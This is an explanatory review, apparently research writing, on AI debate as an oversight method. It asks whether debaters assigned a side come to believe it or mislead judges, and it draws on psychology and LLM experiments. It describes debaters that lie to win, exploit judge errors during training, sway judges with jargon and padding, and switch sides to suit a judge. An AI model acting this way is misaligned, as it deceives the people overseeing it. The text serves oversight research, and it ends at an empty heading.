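# Does arguing for an assigned position entrench AI debaters and mislead judges?

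## How AI debate works and where an assigned side could do harm

In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other about a question, and a judge decides which of them is right. The judge is a person or a weaker AI that could not reliably answer the question alone. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker supervisor check the work of a stronger system. In most experiments so far, researchers have told each debater which answer to defend, regardless of which answer it would have given by itself. A debater with an assigned side has a reason to win whether or not its answer is true, and it may also come to believe the answer it was told to defend. Either effect could make debate a worse method of oversight than it appears to be.

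Debate is meant to address a weakness in how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. But a person who cannot check a whole answer may still be able to follow an argument about one part of it if somebody points to the right part, and in a debate the opponent has an incentive to do so.

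### One debate, step by step

Suppose a shopkeeper's 300-page lease lets her leave after two years, but she doesn't know this. She asks two copies of a language model, Alice and Bob, whether she can leave then. Both have read the lease. Alice has to defend "yes" and Bob has to defend "no".

In the opening round, Alice quotes clause 14, which lets a tenant end the lease after 24 months. Bob quotes Schedule C, which cancels clause 14 for ground-floor shops like the shopkeeper's. In the next round, Alice quotes the schedule's opening line, which limits it to leases signed before 2020, and the shopkeeper signed in 2023. Bob replies that the landlord must have meant the schedule to cover everybody. The shopkeeper reads the transcript, looks up that one opening line and rules for Alice. If a developer is training the model, the verdict becomes a reward of one point for Alice and none for Bob, and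 the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce speeches like Alice's.

Research versions of debate add rules. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates on questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Both debaters wrote at the same time, with a limit of 150 words per speech, and a tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story. Each debater also had a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge could see.

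Michael and colleagues, whose main experiment used people as debaters, had the judge state a probability for each answer before the debate and again in every round. A debater's score was log₂ *p*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the shopkeeper's final probability for "yes" is 80%, Alice scores −0.32 and Bob −2.32. The judge's score was the logarithm of the probability on the *correct* answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Unlike the judge's score, a debater's score depends on which answer is correct only through the judge's final probability.

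### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to keep the story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, and the opponent needs to expose only one flaw to win. If this is right, we can hope that two well-trained debaters will both settle on honest argument.

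Irving and colleagues treated the assumption as something to test in each setting. Their theoretical support for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The analogy replaces the human judge with a fast checking program *H*. Given only a question *q*, *H* can settle problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one debater, Alice, can give *H* a piece of evidence *x* to check, *H* can also settle problems in the class NP, where the answer is yes if there is some *x* with *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. If the other debater, Bob, can then object, Alice wins only with an *x* that survives every possible reply *y*, or ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow as a power of the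 question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that one number. But the argument assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the last small step right, which human judges are not guaranteed to do.

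The same paper reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. One player was honest and the other argued for a wrong digit. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels revealed in debate. In those debates, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could leave its claim open and win if the judge made any mistake, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. Committing to an answer therefore made lying harder, so being tied to a position can also help the judge. However, the players were search programs that had no opinions to change and wrote no prose.

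In the 2018 design, debaters must stick to an answer, but they choose it themselves. Both may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. An agent that drops its answer halfway through loses, which Irving and colleagues concede is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. They fixed the roles of honest player and liar for experiments, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, a debater free to choose would do best to be honest. Later researchers kept the fixed roles, and much of the evidence on debate comes from a version in which one debater has to defend the wrong answer.

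The proposal also lists reasons to worry. One is that judges may suffer from belief bias, accepting an argument because its conclusion fits what they already think. Another is that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest would not clearly solve this, because nobody has a definition of honesty to reward, and debaters who are rewarded together could agree on a consistent lie.

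### Debate as training and debate as advice

The 2018 proposal is a training method. The debates take place while the developer is building the model, and the finished model answers questions without debating. The shopkeeper could also use a debate as advice, reading it and making her decision without changing the model. Most experiments with language models use debate this second way, largely because it costs less. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe their own tests of this kind as a proxy for the training method, since in theory supervision is sure to be accurate only if the debaters have finished training on the judge's verdicts.

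When debate serves as advice, a bad verdict affects one decision, and any drift in Bob's views ends with the transcript because the model's weights have not changed. In training, a bad verdict reinforces whatever behavior produced it, so over thousands of debates a model can learn which errors its judge makes and exploit them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) discuss this failure as "judge hacking" in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. An experiment on untrained debaters can miss it.

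### Who picks the side

When experimenters assign the sides, they usually take a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and give one answer to each debater. If the debaters are copies of the same model, and that model has a settled view of the question, one copy must argue against that view. In the lease example, that copy is Bob. If the shopkeeper had asked him directly, he would have told her that she can leave.

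In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it prefers, and the opponent automatically gets the other, so half of the debaters still have an assigned side. They ran no new debates for this condition, but went back to their assigned debates and labelled as protagonist the debater whose side matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. This shows how judges respond when a debater's side matches its own answer, but cannot show how choosing a side affects a debater.

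Letting debaters choose their side doesn't guarantee sincerity either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models to pick a side on moral and other contested questions after describing a judge likely to disagree with them. The models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but they rarely switched when no judge was described.

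A third arrangement builds the side into a role. One AI, the proposer, offers an answer, and another, the critic, responds to it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in both roles on mathematics problems and described the critic's turn as "without assigned sides". One version of the critic's instructions even told it to confirm correct solutions. But the critic was rewarded for votes against the proposer. The judge voted eight times on each solution, the proposer received the share *r* of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − *r*. If six votes went to the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic that honestly confirms a correct solution helps lower its own reward, so in practice its role is to argue against the proposer.

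Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it without help from an opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst case of RLHF. The consultant defends the wrong answer exactly half of the time and has twice a debater's word allowance, so the judge sees the same amount of text in both settings. Their judges were more accurate with debate. Kenton and colleagues found the same, but caution that a consultant who is wrong half of the time is probably an easy baseline to beat. They also tested open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own answer. This is closer to daily life, where people often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, a position that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens to consultancy.

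The consultant in ordinary consultancy is also assigned a side, so comparing debate with consultancy measures the value of an opponent but gives little evidence about whether assigning sides does harm. To test for that harm, researchers have to vary how the debater gets its side and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

### Belief, confidence and the verdict

Arguing for an assigned side could do harm in at least three ways. It could change the debater's own belief, raise the debater's confidence from round to round, or lead the judge to follow something other than the truth. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

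Arguing for a side may change what a debater believes. Before the debate Bob, asked privately, puts the chance that "no" is correct at 30%. Afterwards Bob puts it at 60%, although Alice has just produced the line that refutes it. This shift towards the side one has argued is called self-persuasion. If Bob had leaned towards "no" from the start and moved from 60% to 90% despite the same evidence, it would also be entrenchment. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) defines entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of existing leanings regardless of evidence. In either case, Bob may have expected to lose throughout, and the shopkeeper may have ruled correctly.

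He and colleagues leave open whether a language model has beliefs as people do, and measure only what its output expresses. Even this is hard to measure, because a model's answer can change when the question is reworded. Carro and colleagues (2025) put each of 300 scenarios to each model five times, took the most common answer, and then reworded the scenario to see whether the answer held. They dropped every scenario on which any of the four models was inconsistent, which left 145. A change of answer after a debate means little unless it is larger than the change that rewording alone would produce.

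A debater's confidence that it will win is separate from its belief that its answer is true. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had models debate policy motions on assigned sides and place a private bet, from 0 to 100, on their own victory after each speech. Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to about 100, but both tended to rise as the debate went on, a pattern known as confidence escalation. Alice and Bob could each go from 60 to 80 without changing their views of the lease, and the shopkeeper could still find the right line. Tone is also separate from confidence, since Bob can sound completely certain while privately betting that he will lose.

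A debater can also mislead the judge without any change in its own beliefs, through persuasion bias. Suppose that Bob never doubts that the shopkeeper can leave and expects to lose, but fills its last speech with legal terms. The judge is impressed and rules for "no". A developer who checked Bob's beliefs before and after the debate would find nothing wrong with them. Yet Bob has lied by the definition of Carro and colleagues, which requires a debater to disbelieve the false answer it defends. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that tactics such as jargon and padding, taken together, moved human verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

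## What arguing for an assigned side does to people

Psychologists were asking people to argue for positions they did not hold decades before anyone proposed AI debate. In most of these experiments, a researcher assigns someone a side, has them prepare or make a case for it, and then asks for their private opinion. That opinion usually moves towards the assigned side, but by less than the early experiments suggested. Some of the shift can appear before the person has argued at all.

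### Speaking and writing against one's own view

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarizes Janis and King's (1954) finding that people who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved towards that view. They moved further than people who only heard the speech, or who read out a prepared text and concentrated on their delivery. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments.

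Later researchers did not always find that improvising increases attitude change. Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, had people improvise a speech in one study and a letter in another. Their attitudes changed no more than those of people given a more passive task. In *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, improvising changed attitudes more than passive exposure did only on a highly important issue.

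Festinger and Carlsmith had a different explanation, cognitive dissonance, which is the discomfort of holding two thoughts that conflict. Someone who believes X but has just said "not X" feels this discomfort, though less so if they had a good reason to say it, such as a large payment. They treated total dissonance as depending on *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is everything that conflicts with having made the statement and *C* is everything that justifies it. If *D* is 4, raising *C* from 1 to 12 cuts the fraction from 0.8 to 0.25. People who are paid more should therefore have less need to change their minds.

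To test this, they had male students at Stanford spend half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then another half hour giving 48 pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was working for the researchers, that these dull tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not been asked to tell anyone the tasks were fun, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

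These averages come from only 20 students per group, after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 others, seven of them from the $1 group. Three of the 11 had refused the job, and two had admitted to the next participant that the work was boring. People who resist an assignment like this are probably also the hardest to persuade, so leaving them out can make the assignment look more persuasive than it was.

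Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) kept such people in the main analysis of *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, a study of 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It followed a 1983 study by Croyle and Cooper rather than the 1959 experiment. The 1983 study varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay and had only ten people in each condition.

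In most of the laboratories, the students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. An experimenter reminded one group that they were free to refuse and had them sign a form. A second group was told to begin, with no such reminder. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Dissonance theory in its usual form predicts the most attitude change in the first group, because students who were told to write can attribute their arguments to the experimenter's instruction.

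Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinions. On a scale from 1 to 9, support for higher fees averaged 2.60 among students with a free choice, 2.66 among students without one, and 2.14 among those who wrote about other policies. The effect of free choice was −0.03 standard deviations, and the effect of arguing for higher fees was 0.26.

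The replication reproduced the effect of arguing but not the effect of choosing to argue. The effect of arguing matters more for AI debate, where a debater with an assigned side has no choice. It was small, though. Students who argued for higher fees ended up about half a point more favourable than the others and were still strongly opposed.

Vaidis and colleagues also asked how the students had felt while writing. Those who wrote in favour of higher fees felt more conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those with a free choice, the students who felt most conflicted were the least favourable to higher fees afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds to relieve the conflict. Other psychologists criticized the replication. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) replied in *When replication fails* that studies of this type often have too few participants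 and that their reliability remains in serious doubt.

### Random sides at debating tournaments

Unlike a student with five minutes to write about fees, competitive debaters have an opponent, a judge and a reason to argue well. Their tournaments also assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) used this random assignment to run a field experiment with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. The debates covered 19 motions, including ones on geoengineering and the break-up of technology companies.

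In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then debated for about an hour. They filled in one survey just before the debate and another just after, before they knew who had won. Because the debaters were randomly assigned to propose or oppose the motion, any consistent difference between the two groups' answers must come from the assignment.

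One set of questions asked debaters for the probability that a factual statement was true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, which would help one side if true. Debaters could win money for accurate answers. A debater who reported a probability *r* had a 1 − (*R* − *r*)² chance of winning a prize, where *R* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. An answer of 70% therefore gave a 91% chance if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Debaters did best by reporting exactly what they believed, so shading an answer towards their own side reduced their expected winnings.

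Debaters also gave the probability that the proposing side would win most of the *other* debates on the same motion. This measures their confidence in the case, separate from how well they expected to perform. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one with a connection to the motion. The table shows how much more the proposing debaters favoured the proposing side than the opposing debaters did.

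| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence in the case | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points (online only) |
| Charity, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps (not significant) | 0.20 steps |

The two groups had the same factual beliefs before they knew the motion or their side, so the seven-point gap opened during the 15 minutes of preparation. Both sides moved by similar amounts, so the average debater shifted by roughly half the gap.

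An hour of hearing the other side did not close the gap between debaters assigned to opposite sides. None of the changes between the two surveys was statistically significant, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest narrowing. Debaters did learn more of the opposing case. At the online tournaments, they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. The gap in factual beliefs between debaters whose politics matched the proposing side and the rest also shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this political gap narrowed because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, while the gap between assigned sides lasted because the debate kept reinforcing it. If they are right, a debate can reduce the disagreements people arrive with while preserving those it created.

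On the second day of the online tournaments, the shift in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its size just after the debates. Larger prizes for accuracy did not clearly reduce it either, and it seems nobody has found a prize large enough to eliminate it. In the same tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs before the debate was 7.5 points on questions with a €5 prize and 8.1 points on questions with a €50 prize. The larger prize may have reduced the gap in confidence, which fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

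Debaters with more than the median number of years in debating had a smaller factual gap than the others, 4.1 points against 10.0, but just as large a gap in confidence. A lack of awareness among debaters doesn't seem to explain the effect. The online adjudicators, most of them experienced debaters, predicted a factual gap of 10.5 points when the actual gap was 7.8, and their predictions about confidence were nearly exact.

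The average effect across the three measures is 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.87 average that Schwardmann and colleagues calculate for seven laboratory studies. Some of the difference may come from journals' preference for large effects, and some from the choice of topic, since laboratory researchers can pick questions on which people are easily swayed. At the tournaments, the factual shift was three times the average on a motion about private military companies and close to zero on several others. The laboratory studies also include tasks quite different from debating, such as financial advice and wage bargaining.

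### What happens before the first speech

Preparing to argue for a position may be enough to move people toward it, even if they never argue for it. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, asked 50 students at Ohio State University whether college should offer a general education or prepare students for a specialized career. Greenwald then told each student to expect to write essays for one of the two positions, and that the choice of position was arbitrary. The students judged the validity of ten short arguments, five for each position, and gave their opinion again, but never wrote the essays. On a scale from 0 to 20, where high numbers favour specialized education, the second opinions averaged 12.0 among students who expected to argue for it and 9.4 among those who expected to argue for general education.

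More surprisingly, how students judged the ten arguments depended on which side they expected to defend. Greenwald scored each student from −10 (always siding with general education) to +10 (always siding with specialized education). When students expected to defend their own view, the two camps were 7.95 points apart. A separate group of 48 students who expected no essay were 5.44 points apart, so people ordinarily favour arguments for what they already think. But when students expected to argue *against* their own view, the camps were only 1.70 points apart, and neither leaned significantly towards either position.

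Being assigned the other side therefore made people fairer readers, which complicates the worry about assigned sides. If Alice and Bob both thought that the shopkeeper could leave, and Bob had to argue that she could not, he would read the lease more evenly. Alice would be at risk of entrenchment, because her assignment agrees with her opinion. Greenwald did not establish that an agreeing assignment makes bias worse than normal, since the difference from the group that wrote no essay could have been due to chance. He also warned that the even-handedness may extend only to arguments a person has not met before.

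It also matters whether people know their side when they first see the evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of people negotiate over a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case, then said what settlement would be fair and predicted what the judge had awarded. Some learned before reading which party they would represent, and others learned it only afterwards. The pairs who knew beforehand were further apart on both questions and settled less often.

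Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their role before reading, though the effect was much smaller. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the effect on judgements of fairness fell from 1.09 standard deviations in the original to 0.65 in the replication, and the effect on predictions of the award fell from 0.93 to 0.39. As with the essays and the tournaments, the effect persisted in careful work but shrank considerably.

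### Committing to a position in front of others

A debater who takes a position in front of an opponent and a judge may find it hard to back down later. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, measured how firmly people hold to an answer once they have recorded it. Participants chose their own answers, so the experiment shows the effect of commitment without an assigned side.

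Researchers asked 101 students at New York University to say which of three lines matched a given line in length, an easy task. On 24 of the 36 trials, the students first received fake answers from three other people, who all appeared to give the same wrong answer. In the anonymous version, these answers appeared as lights on a panel. The researchers counted how often the students repeated the mistake.

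| What the student did before seeing the others' answers | Average number of mistakes copied |
|---|---|
| Recorded nothing | 5.9 |
| Wrote an answer on a pad and later erased it | 3.9 |
| Wrote an answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.4 |
| Wrote an answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.4 |

Even writing a note that nobody else would ever see made people harder to sway. A lasting record had a much larger effect, and signing it did not increase that effect. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with the unsigned sheet also felt as if others could see it, which would explain why the signed and unsigned conditions had similar results.

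Commitment made these students more accurate only because their first answers were nearly always right, and it would have hurt them if they had started with a mistake. When experimenters assign the correct answer to one debater and the wrong answer to the other, commitment makes both harder to persuade, including the one who should change position. The experiment recorded what students reported, not what they privately thought, so it does not show whether the committed students were more convinced or just more stubborn.

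### Rival explanations and what each one needs

There are at least five possible explanations for why an advocate's opinion changes or stays the same, and they lead to different predictions when the side is assigned.

| Mechanism | How it works | Prediction for an imposed side | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Arguing against one's own view is uncomfortable, and changing the view brings relief | Little change, because the assignment excuses the argument | A motive to be consistent |
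| One-sided search | The advocate collects reasons for one side and forgets how lopsided the collection is | As much change as with a chosen side | One-sided text |
| Biased reading | The role affects how the advocate interprets the evidence | More change if the role comes before the evidence | A wish to win, or possibly just the role |
| Reputation | The advocate sticks to a public statement so as not to look inconsistent | Little change in private, or before speaking | An audience whose opinion matters to the advocate |
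| Assignment as a hint | The advocate assumes that there was a good reason to assign this side | Change, unless the advocate knows that the choice was random | Trust in whoever assigned the side |

Classic dissonance theory explains these findings poorly. In the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, students who were told to write changed their views as much as those given a free choice. Tournament debaters shifted even though everyone in the room knew that their sides had been picked by chance. Greenwald's students shifted before they had said anything they disagreed with. Some psychologists now hold that inconsistency can produce dissonance without free choice, which would fit the replication better. But this version still doesn't explain why people change when they argue for what they already believe, and in a preliminary experiment by Greenwald, most of the shift seemed to come from those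 people.

One-sided search has the most direct evidence. Just before a debate, the tournament debaters could name almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the shift in confidence in the case, but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. These estimates assume that nothing else affects both the arguments debaters can name and what they believe, which is hard to guarantee. Even if this assumption holds, the imbalance leaves most of the factual shift unexplained.

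One-sided search misleads people because they tend to count the reasons they have and neglect how they found them. Suppose somebody spends 15 minutes looking for reasons why the shopkeeper cannot leave, and finds four. If such a search would turn up four plausible reasons whether or not she can leave, then finding them is no evidence that she can't, and the searcher's opinion should not change.

Festinger and Carlsmith thought they had ruled out this explanation for their own result. They recorded what the students told the next participant, and raters judged the students paid $20 slightly more persuasive, if anything, than those paid $1. Yet the students paid $1 were the ones who changed their minds. This would be a strong objection if the difference between the two groups were secure, but each group had only 20 students, and the later experiments that used free choice in place of money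 have not held up.

The lawsuit experiments are the best evidence for biased reading, because everyone read the same pages and the only difference was when they were given their role. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that negotiators' views of a fair wage favoured their own side more when they had more background information about the dispute. More information apparently gives people more to interpret in their own favour. This bias was greatest before the bargaining and shrank after it, unlike the gap at the debating tournaments, perhaps because negotiators have to reach an agreement and debaters do not. Greenwald's results limit what biased reading can explain, because the students assigned to the opposing side read the arguments evenly and did not start to favour that side.

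Reputation cannot explain the shift at the tournaments, because the shift appeared before anybody had spoken, in private surveys that paid for accuracy. After the debate, debaters said the arguments were more evenly balanced than they had said before it, though pride might have kept them from admitting this. Reputation better explains why people hold on to an answer they have already given, as in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

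The public draw at a tournament is random, so debaters also have no reason to treat their assignment as evidence about which side is right. In many other settings an advocate could reasonably do so. A lawyer, for example, may think that a client would not have sued without a case.

Some psychologists believe that people persuade themselves in order to persuade others better, since people who believe what they are saying show fewer signs of insincerity. Tournament debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side got slightly higher scores from the adjudicators, but this result was only marginally significant. If they are right, self-persuasion depends on wanting to win.

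Dissonance and reputation are the least likely of these mechanisms to carry over to a language model, because dissonance requires discomfort and reputation requires caring what an audience thinks. A model could still imitate people who behave in these ways, having learned from their writing. One-sided search needs no motive, because a model's own speeches stay in the text from which it produces its next answer, and it only has to give them too much weight. Taking the assignment as a hint needs no motive either, because an instruction to defend "no" can look like information about the answer. Biased reading might work the same way if the instruction comes before the evidence.

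An experiment can distinguish these possibilities. If one-sided text is responsible, Bob should lean towards "no" after writing three speeches for that side, and deleting the speeches should remove the lean. If Bob is treating his assigned side as a hint, the lean should appear before the first speech and shrink when the instructions explain that a coin toss decided the sides.

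## Whether language models come to believe the side they argue

Language models often answer a question differently after a debate or an essay than before. This may be because a model's answer follows whatever text it has just read, no matter who wrote it, rather than because the model persuades itself as people do. Models told to play someone whose view they do not share also often drift back towards their own.

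### What counts as a model's belief

Researchers usually say a model believes something if it gives the same answer when they repeat the question and when they reword it. Carro and colleagues (2025) used both tests to choose their 145 questions. They also asked each question six times and used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. Entropy is zero if a model always gives the same answer, and log 3, or about 1.10, if its responses are split evenly among the two possible answers and refusals to choose. GPT-4o's highest entropy on any question was 0.45, which corresponds to five answers one way and one the other. The four models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021, so they nearly always gave the same answer. But the instructions required a clear stance in 50 words or fewer, and a model with no real preference could still pick the same side each time. Carro and colleagues call their method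 "relatively weak".

An answer given after a debate is harder to interpret. By then Bob's context, the text the model reads before producing each answer, contains an instruction to defend "no" and three speeches for "no". If Bob now answers "no" in private, it may have changed its assessment of the lease. It may also still be following the instruction, or continuing several pages of text that mostly support "no".

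Asking a fresh copy of the model, without the transcript, does not solve this problem. Conversations do not change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the fresh copy will answer as Bob did before the debate.

Training can make a shift last. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) told a small model, Mistral 7B, to play a political partisan and asked it 100 questions 20 times each. They then trained the same model on its 2,000 answers, in under ten minutes on one graphics card. In later debates, characters played by the retrained model drifted towards the partisan view, even though their instructions had not changed. However, this training taught the model to imitate interview answers and did not reward it for winning debates. Most of the experiments below keep the model's weights fixed, so they measure temporary shifts.

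### The Martingale Score

A single change in belief cannot show entrenchment, because the model may have found good evidence for what it already thought. He et al. therefore look for a pattern across many questions. A rational reasoner does not expect its belief to rise or fall on average. Someone who is 60% sure of something and expects to be 70% sure tomorrow should already be 70% sure. Under this condition, called the martingale property, the average change in belief, Δ*b*, should be zero for every value of the prior belief, *b*.

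To test a model, He and colleagues fit a straight line through its changes of belief:

Δ*b* = β₁*b* + β₀ + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. A positive slope means that the model tends to raise high probabilities further, lower low ones further, or both.

| Prior belief | Entrenched model moves to | Change | Rational model moves to | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | −6 | 30% | +10 |
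| 40% | 38% | −2 | 30% | −10 |
| 60% | 62% | +2 | 50% | −10 |
| 80% | 86% | +6 | 90% | +10 |

The entrenched model has a slope of 0.2, because every extra 10 points of prior belief add 2 points to the change. The other model's beliefs change more, but its prior beliefs do not predict the direction, so its slope is zero.

A model can score zero and still reason badly, for example by ignoring all evidence and never changing its beliefs, or by raising every probability by five points. Imprecise measurement can also hide entrenchment. If a prior belief is measured too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower, which reduces the slope.

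He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and rate how strongly the text supported an answer. They did not ask the models for their own probabilities because such reports are often unreliable. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems.

They tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. Each model reasoned step by step alone in one setup, and in the other debated a copy of itself that held the opposite position. Each model was run with three prompts, which gives 18 scores for each combination of question type and setup. The table shows the average of each set of 18 scores and how many were significantly above zero.

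| Kind of question | Average score, reasoning alone | Significantly positive | Average score, debate | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| Opinions | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper decisions | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

Models that reasoned alone became entrenched on all three kinds of question. Debate seems to have prevented this on forecasts but made it worse on paper decisions. The scores look small because they measure a single step of reasoning, but the effect can build up over many steps. The debate scores are less precise, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

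No model was consistently the most open-minded. With no special prompt, GPT-4o scored only 0.002 when it reasoned alone about forecasts, compared with 0.076 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But when GPT-4o debated paper decisions, it scored 0.189. Telling models to think critically hardly helped, lowering their average score from 0.075 to 0.072. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score in any debate, 0.252, when it had been told to think critically.

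These debate scores are weak evidence about whether debaters persuade themselves. GPT-4o rated the text of the debates, which debaters write to support their assigned side. If Bob's third speech is more forceful than its first, GPT-4o may rate Bob's belief as stronger even if Bob would give the same private answer as before.

Entrenchment seems to go with worse forecasts. When models reasoned alone, those with entrenchment scores near zero predicted events slightly better than a constant guess of 50%, and those with scores of about 0.04 did worse than that guess. He et al. describe this link as causal, but it comes from comparing different models and prompts, which may differ in other ways. They found no such link for paper decisions, perhaps because the conference's decisions are a poor guide to which papers deserve acceptance.

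### Stated beliefs and behaviour after a debate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models directly before and after debates in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They paired models from different companies and chose cases on which the two disagreed: 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, such as whether to answer a suspicious request. The models discussed each case for ten rounds.

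Geng and colleagues measured stated beliefs by asking each model which of two statements it agreed with more. They measured behaviour by putting the model in a situation and asking what it would do. In one case, the model played a city official deciding whether to allow a street performance that lacked some of its permits. Another model then judged which of the two statements the decision fitted. The table gives the share of cases in which each model switched sides.

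| Model | Changed its stated belief | Changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |

Models' stated beliefs and decisions often don't change together. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decisions more often than its stated beliefs, while the other three models changed their stated beliefs more often. When one model tried to persuade another without a debate, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who only asks a model what it thinks could miss a change in what it does.

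These debates had no assigned sides. The instructions told each model that its opponent held the opposite view and that it could argue that its own was correct. When GPT-5 changed its answer, it moved away from the side it had been defending. On a scale from 0 to 100, it moved an average of 29 points from its starting position, and the other models moved between 13 and 19. The opponent's speeches apparently influenced a model more than its own did, which is the reverse of self-persuasion. Some of the movement may reflect caution, because Claude 4 Sonnet refused many of the safety questions and its refusals may have convinced other models that a request was harmful.

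Models also changed their answers without arguing for a side. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to survey questions on topics such as gun control. In a smaller test with conservative texts, it changed 90% of its answers. Geng and colleagues then blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to the survey topics, and Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers. The general slant of a text may matter more than the arguments in it. Geng and colleagues did not test how long any of these changes last.

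### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

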